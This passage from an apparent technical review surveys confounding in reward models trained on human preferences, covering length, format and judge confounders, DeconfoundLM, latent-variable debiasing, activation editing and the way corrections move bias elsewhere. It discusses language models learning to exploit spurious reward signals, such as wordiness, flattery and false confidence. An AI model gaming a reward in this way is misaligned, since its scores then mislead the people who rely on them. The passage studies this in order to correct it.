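Interventions can also help identify the factors, even when the factors influence one another. Kartik Ahuja and colleagues proved in 2023 that, if g is a polynomial, data from interventions that fix individual factors can identify them up to order, shift and scale. Imperfect interventions, which alter a factor without fixing it, may leave it mixed with a few others.

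Sometimes researchers can avoid learning the factors from scratch because they generated the data themselves. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether a military background makes voters rate a politician more highly. An earlier experiment had shown voters randomly chosen biographies, but randomising whole biographies doesn't randomise a single feature, since those that mention the army may also differ in education or length. Imai and Nakamura had the open model Llama 3 write or repeat the biographies, and took the exact internal representation from which it produced each text. They then learned a summary of the confounding features from this representation and adjusted for it. They found that military experience had no significant effect on average. Voters may also overlook or misread a feature for unrecorded reasons.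 To estimate the effect of the feature as voters perceive it, the method uses the feature actually present in the text as an instrument.

### Learning from several environments

A third addition is data from several environments, such as hospitals, cities or years. Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for a representation on which the same classifier is best in every environment. This should exclude spurious features, because their relation to the label changes between environments. Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention*, point out that the method needs many sufficiently varied environments and reduces to ordinary training with only one.

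Yong Lin and colleagues, who introduced a method called ZIN, proved in 2022 that a program cannot in general work out the environments from a pooled dataset without further information or assumptions. Suppose, for example, that "greasy" points to the right label 75% of the time in every city, while "drive-thru" points to the right label 90% of the time in one city and 60% in another. The two cities contribute equally many reviews, and the words are independent given the label. In the pooled data, each word is right 75% of the time, and they are still independent given the label. The pooled data would be identical if "drive-thru" were the stable word and "greasy" the one that varied, so a program given only the pooled reviews cannot determine which word will be reliable in a third city.

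Lin and colleagues' method therefore uses extra recorded information, such as time or place, to infer how to divide the data into environments. The division has to expose the changes in every spurious feature, and the extra information must not help predict the label once the stable features are known. Someone has to judge whether a given variable meets this second requirement.

Li and Xie's own method uses a single environment and a form of matching. They train one network normally and assume it has learned the spurious feature. They then draw a subsample in which that network's predictions are unrelated to the true labels, and train a second network on it. If most pictures of the digit 0 are red and most of 1 are green, the first network learns colour, the subsample balances colour across the digits, and the second network has to learn shape.

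The method depends mainly on the assumption that the first network learns the spurious word. If "drive-thru" is right 90% of the time in the training city and "greasy" 75%, the first network relies on "drive-thru", and balancing leaves the second network with "greasy". In the city where "drive-thru" is right only 60% of the time, the first network relies on "greasy", so balancing removes the stable word and the second network learns the spurious one. Li and Xie offer a way to check which of these has happened, but it needs extra information about the environment. Their proof also excludes hidden variables that affect both the features and the label, so it does not cover a restaurant type that has left no trace in the review.

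## How do these limits show up in reward models trained on human preferences?

A reward model is a network that learns to score answers by training on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly, so it learns to exploit any spurious association in the scores.

The usual form is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer y to answer y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

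$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

A reward model scores answers to a prompt, and a function converts the scores into probabilities for people's choices. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In most datasets, nobody randomised how long the answers were or which person judged which prompt.

### Length, format, topic and judge

Suppose careful answers tend to be longer, and people prefer careful answers. Length then corresponds to "drive-thru" and care to restaurant type, so length predicts which answer people choose even if it doesn't affect their choice. But length or bold text may also sway some judges directly. This is a real effect on the label, like the loan officers' prejudice in the first section, and it would remain after a perfect adjustment for care. Researchers usually call both the correlation and the direct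 effect "bias" and rarely separate them.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two answers explaining why leaves change colour. A widely used reward model scored a long, wrong answer that used bold text and invented an "autumn hormone" slightly higher than a short, correct one.

Reward models can also be biased against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, took correct answers to school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model lengthen them to an average of 477. An older reward model chose the correct answer over a wrong one far more often when the correct answer had been lengthened. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, were more likely to reject a correct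 answer when it was wordy.

Overlap is poor when topic is the confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that language models tend to answer professional questions formally and casual ones informally, so the data contain few informal answers to professional questions and few formal answers to casual ones.

The judge can also be a confounder, because people often write the prompts whose answers they judge. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a population that mixes medical experts and lay users. Suppose half the judges are experts, who ask specialised questions 80% of the time and prefer the more technical answer 70% of the time, whatever the question. The other half are lay users, who ask specialised questions 20% of the time and prefer the more technical answer 30% of the time. The technical answer then wins 62% of the time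 on specialised questions and 38% of the time on others, the same numbers as in the restaurant reviews. A reward model would learn that specialised questions call for technical answers, even though lay users who ask those questions prefer technical answers only 30% of the time.

Without a record of the judges' expertise, these data look just like data from a world where all judges are alike and specialised questions make everyone prefer technical answers.

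*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that paid annotators' working conditions are a plausible and testable source of distortion. These conditions would confound the data if, for instance, the most hurried annotators also received a different mix of prompts.

### Subtracting a confounder that somebody recorded

Companies could also use their records of clicks and bookings instead of judges' choices. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) illustrates the risk of confounding with a rental site where listings with "affordable" in the title get more reservations, probably because they are cheap. A model trained on these records might call a luxury riverside property affordable.

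To see whether a model would pick up such a signal, Loghmani used answers from Academia Stack Exchange. Answers posted on Mondays get higher scores than those posted on Fridays. Questions and page views show the same pattern, which suggests that traffic explains it better than quality does. Loghmani put "Happy Monday!" at the start of every Monday answer and trained a model to prefer higher-scoring answers. This model used "Happy" in 21.2% of its answers, compared with 13.7% for a model that only imitated the data.

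Loghmani also tested how useful such records are, using headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. A model trained on the experiments' head-to-head comparisons ranked new pairs of headlines with an area under the ROC curve of 0.82. A model trained on the click rate of one headline from each experiment reached 0.74. The second model had only about a quarter as many headlines to learn from, so confounding can't explain the whole gap.

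Tuning a model on held-out records can mislead anyone who has no experiment to check against. Click rates rise and fall from month to month, and the held-out records share those swings. When Loghmani tuned the model's regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its data, the best setting was 18,000 on held-out records and 50,000 on the experiments. Ordinary validation therefore favoured a model that had learned too much of the confounding.

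Loghmani's remedy, DeconfoundLM, assumes that the outcome is a sum of two parts, one due to the text and one due to the recorded confounders C:

$$y = g(\text{text}) + h(C) + \text{noise}$$

The analyst estimates h, subtracts it from each outcome, and trains the reward model on what is left. Loghmani tested this on simulated data about sports headlines. A headline's performance was its sentiment, from negative to positive, plus 0.1 times its topic's popularity, plus noise. East Coast teams were the most popular. In one version, popularity was independent of sentiment. In the other, called entangled, popularity fell by 10.5 for each unit increase in sentiment, so negative headlines tended to be about more popular topics.

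In the entangled version, an extra unit of sentiment adds 1 to performance directly and subtracts 0.1 × 10.5 = 1.05 through its link with popularity. Observed performance therefore hardly varies with sentiment, although sentiment is the only feature of the headline that affects performance. A plain regression on popularity would also understate popularity's effect, since popular stories are gloomier. Loghmani therefore estimated the effect with an instrumental variable, as described in the previous section.

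The table gives the average sentiment of 3,000 generated headlines and the number that mention an East Coast team. Before any training on outcomes, the figures were .450 and 696.

| Reward used in training | Independent: sentiment | East Coast teams | Entangled: sentiment | East Coast teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed performance | .727 | 1,190 | .493 | 1,119 |
| Same, with popularity as an extra input | .802 | 544 | .494 | 845 |
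| Popularity's effect subtracted (DeconfoundLM) | .842 | 531 | .850 | 490 |
| True sentiment plus noise | .881 | 466 | .881 | 466 |

Giving the reward model the confounder as an input worked fairly well in the independent case but failed in the entangled case. Subtraction worked in both.

A later version of *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* compares DeconfoundLM with methods that assume invariance, the idea that the reward should not change with the confounder. One of these methods, ODIN, separates a quality score from length. With entangled confounding, DeconfoundLM's objective score was over 16% higher than those of ODIN and the other baselines.

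Changing only a topic's popularity should not change the reward. Methods often enforce this invariance by making the reward statistically unrelated to the confounder, which is a stricter requirement. Suppose headlines about popular topics have an average sentiment of 0.3 and other headlines average 0.6. A correct reward for sentiment is then lower on average for popular topics. Making the reward unrelated to popularity erases this difference, which is part of the signal. Subtraction removes only popularity's own contribution, so the difference in sentiment remains.

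DeconfoundLM needs every confounder to be named and recorded, and a believable way to estimate its effect. The simulations had a single confounder, which the method was given, so they don't test how it handles unnamed ones. The Stack Exchange and Upworthy data support the diagnosis of confounding, but the evidence that DeconfoundLM corrects it comes from simulation. Loghmani notes that even the recorded dates are ambiguous, because a change of editors at Upworthy could alter both a month's click rates and the quality of its headlines.

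### Judges with different aims

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and the two answers together as the treatment and the judge's choice as the outcome. Unconfoundedness then requires that who judges a text is unrelated to what the text is like. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some judges assessed helpfulness and others harmlessness, to test what happens when this condition fails. The two groups wrote very different prompts. An augmented copy adds synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as how a judge of helpfulness would rate answers to a prompt meant to elicit harm.

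The researchers varied the share of training prompts that fitted the judge's aim, from 50% (no confounding) to 100% (as in the original dataset). They tested three reward models on prompts that did not fit the aim. One received the judge's aim as an extra input, and another had a separate output for each aim. The third also had an adversary, a small network trained to predict the aim from the reward model's internal representation, while the reward model was trained to make that prediction as hard as possible.

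| Training prompts that fit the judge's aim | Aim as an input | Separate outputs | Separate outputs and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The better designs helped as long as some prompts crossed over. At 100% there was no overlap, and all three models were barely better than chance, although they were right 64% to 68% of the time on prompts of the usual kind.

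All three models were given each judge's aim, so the confounder in this test was recorded. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say that real datasets rarely record it. Their results are therefore closer to a best case, and they conclude that changes to the model can only partly solve the problem and that data collection has to change.

Their most basic recommendation is to assign prompts to judges at random. This makes a judge's aim independent of the text, even if nobody knows what the aim is. But judges can still disagree. With random prompts, the experts and lay users above would together choose the technical answer 50% of the time, which doesn't match either group's preferences.

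They also want developers to generate pairs of answers that differ in a single feature. The case for this comes from another experiment, with two features that both count, truthfulness and following instructions. Only pairs in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better can reveal how much each feature matters. If the differences within pairs follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

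$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The share of revealing pairs, in which the two features favor different responses, is 50% when the features are unrelated and 14% when their correlation is 0.9. In the UltraFeedback dataset, the correlation is 0.63, which gives 28%. Reward models trained at a correlation of 0.9 got 57.8% of the revealing pairs right, compared with 64.5% for models trained at zero.

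Such a pair is a manufactured matched pair, so nobody has to search for a good match. But someone has to decide which feature to vary, and the language model has to vary it without changing anything else. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest asking judges to explain their choices, which might reveal features nobody has named. But like the doctors in the ventilation study, judges can report only the reasons they are aware of.

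### Latent variables with a guarantee

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to separate wanted from unwanted features in the text. They assume that a set of latent variables generates each prompt and answer through a reversible function. Their main theorem also assumes a recorded stand-in for the bias, S, such as the answer's length. They treat the latent variables that depend on S as spurious and the largest set independent of S as clean.

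According to the theorem, a model that reproduces the joint distribution of texts and S will recover the clean variables as a group, up to a reversible relabelling. The main condition is that S must noticeably shift the distribution of everything involving the spurious variables. Two values of S can be enough for this. An earlier result of this kind needed 2n + 1 values for n spurious variables because its proof first identified each spurious variable separately, a step the new proof skips.

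The researchers train a variational autoencoder with an added penalty that keeps the clean part unrelated to S, then train the reward model on the clean part alone. On synthetic data, the recovered variables matched the true ones with an R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

Two other tests used text. In one, "Yes, you are right." was added to the start of many preferred answers in the training data, and this pattern was weaker in the test data. In the other, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the degrees of mismatch.

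| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues' method | .63 | .60 |
| Earlier invariance method | .54 | .34 |
| Ordinary | .47 | .31 |
| Random scores | .49 | .49 |

The gains over ordinary training are large, but .60 is not far above chance. The researchers also planted both biases, so they knew S exactly. In real preference data, the clean variables may not be what we want, because their definition excludes anything related to S. If S is length and careful answers are longer, care counts as spurious, which is the entanglement problem again.

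Ng and colleagues have another theorem for the case where nobody can name the bias. It assumes several judges, each with a reward that is a weighted sum of some of the latent variables, and weights that differ enough from judge to judge. The variables that all the judges use are then identifiable as a group. This group contains exactly the wanted variables if every judge's reward depends on all of them and no unwanted variable affects every judge.

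These conditions are hard to meet. If all the judges like long answers, the method treats length as a real preference. If lay judges can't spot factual errors and so ignore accuracy, the method discards accuracy. The researchers accept that a bias everyone shares would look the same as a real preference. Their experiments test only the theorem with a known S, not the part that deals with unnamed biases.

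### Rewarding answers that fit the prompt

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) define what they want to keep, so they don't have to name any bias. They divide the causes of an answer into the intent of the prompt and artefacts, such as wordiness or flattery, and assume that the artefacts are independent of the prompt.

Their method trains a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer alone. It sees four answers to each prompt, from different sources, so that the artefacts should average out and the common content remain. The reconstruction error is small when an answer reflects its prompt. Training then steers the reward towards

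$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{ordinary}}(x,y) - k \cdot \text{error}(x,y)$$

where k sets how much the fit counts. On the benchmark RewardBench, this raised the accuracy of a reward model with 9 billion parameters from 83.2% to 86.8%. Most of the gain came on reasoning tasks, while accuracy fell by about 1.5 points on safety and on ordinary chat. A refusal looks off-topic to the decoder, so the researchers had to switch the correction off for the most extreme cases.

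The tests give some evidence about unnamed biases. Nobody specified length or flattery as biases for the decoder, yet it favoured the original answer over a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. The ordinary reward model leaned the same way in about three-quarters of comparisons between a longer and a shorter version of one answer, while the corrected model showed almost no preference.

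These are only two artefacts, and both fit the assumption, whereas confounding by the judge's aim does not. When experts ask the specialised questions and also like jargon, jargon is correlated with the prompt, so the method would not be expected to remove it. It is also unclear why the correction improves accuracy. Lu and colleagues argue that preferred answers usually fit their prompts better, but the decoder gave the preferred answer the better score in only 48.7% of the 300 pairs they checked.

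### Editing a finished reward model

Other methods change the reward model's activations when it scores an answer, without changing its training. Shinoda and colleagues specify five biases in advance: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They find the neurons whose activations rise or fall most consistently with each bias, and replace those activations with their median values. The reward should then be what it would have been if the two answers had been alike in format.

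Editing 1.7% of the neurons in one reward model and less than 0.1% in another brought small, uneven benefits. On benchmark questions where the better answer is the plainer one, the first model's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% and the second's fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. When the second model chose between answers for a new training set, it picked the longer one 63.2% of the time before the edit and 63.4% after. Language models trained on the edited models' choices still won more comparisons in most cases, so the edit seems useful, though perhaps not mainly because it removes a preference for length.

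A neuron that tracks length may also track care, so choosing neurons by correlation has the same weakness as the unadjusted steering vectors described earlier. Fein and colleagues control for this better by matching. They take a wordy and a concise correct answer to the same question, average the difference in activations over many questions, and remove that direction p from each activation h:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

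The edit narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers without lowering accuracy on the concise ones. It also reduced the biases related to answer order and hedging. Before the edit, putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer had lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The method did not remove the preference for agreeing with the user or for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that no single direction represents these remaining biases.

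*SteerRM* (2026) also uses paired answers, but suppresses features of a sparse autoencoder. Across six reward models, it raised accuracy by 7.3 points on questions where style and quality conflict.

All three methods need somebody to name the bias and either measure it or write examples of it. There is little evidence on unnamed biases. Shinoda and colleagues report that a language model trained with their edited scores used fewer bulleted lists, which were not among the five biases. Their evidence is one model's answers to the question "Who is Larry Page?".

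### Where the pressure goes next

Removing one named bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model against a leading reward model, with a penalty for each extra token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes.

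A typical correction estimates how strongly the reward depends on length in a fixed benchmark and subtracts that amount, so the dependence measured there is zero by construction. But training moves the language model towards answers that are rare in the benchmark, where the reward may depend differently on length, confidence and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the benchmark alone can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias elsewhere or gone too far, even if the researcher knows the true reward of every benchmark answer. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported enough evidence to distinguish these cases.

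One solution is to train a language model against the corrected reward and then track several features of its answers at once. This shows whether the answers have become biased on those features, but a bias that nobody thought to track could still grow unnoticed.

Some researchers therefore search for biases automatically. Ravuru and Srivastava ran their pattern finder on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences, and it found the known associations with length and formatting without being told to look for them. In one of the six subsets, none of 95 candidate patterns was significant, so that subset may have no such patterns or only ones the program can't express. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generates explanations for a reward model's choices and picks out those based on features that seem unrelated to quality. It then adds each of these features to rejected answers and trains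 the reward model to keep rejecting them.

Both searches use only the prompts, the answers and the choices between them, so they can find a feature of the text such as list length. But a judge's aim or working conditions may not show up in that data, and finding those would require a record of who judged each pair, or prompts assigned at random.
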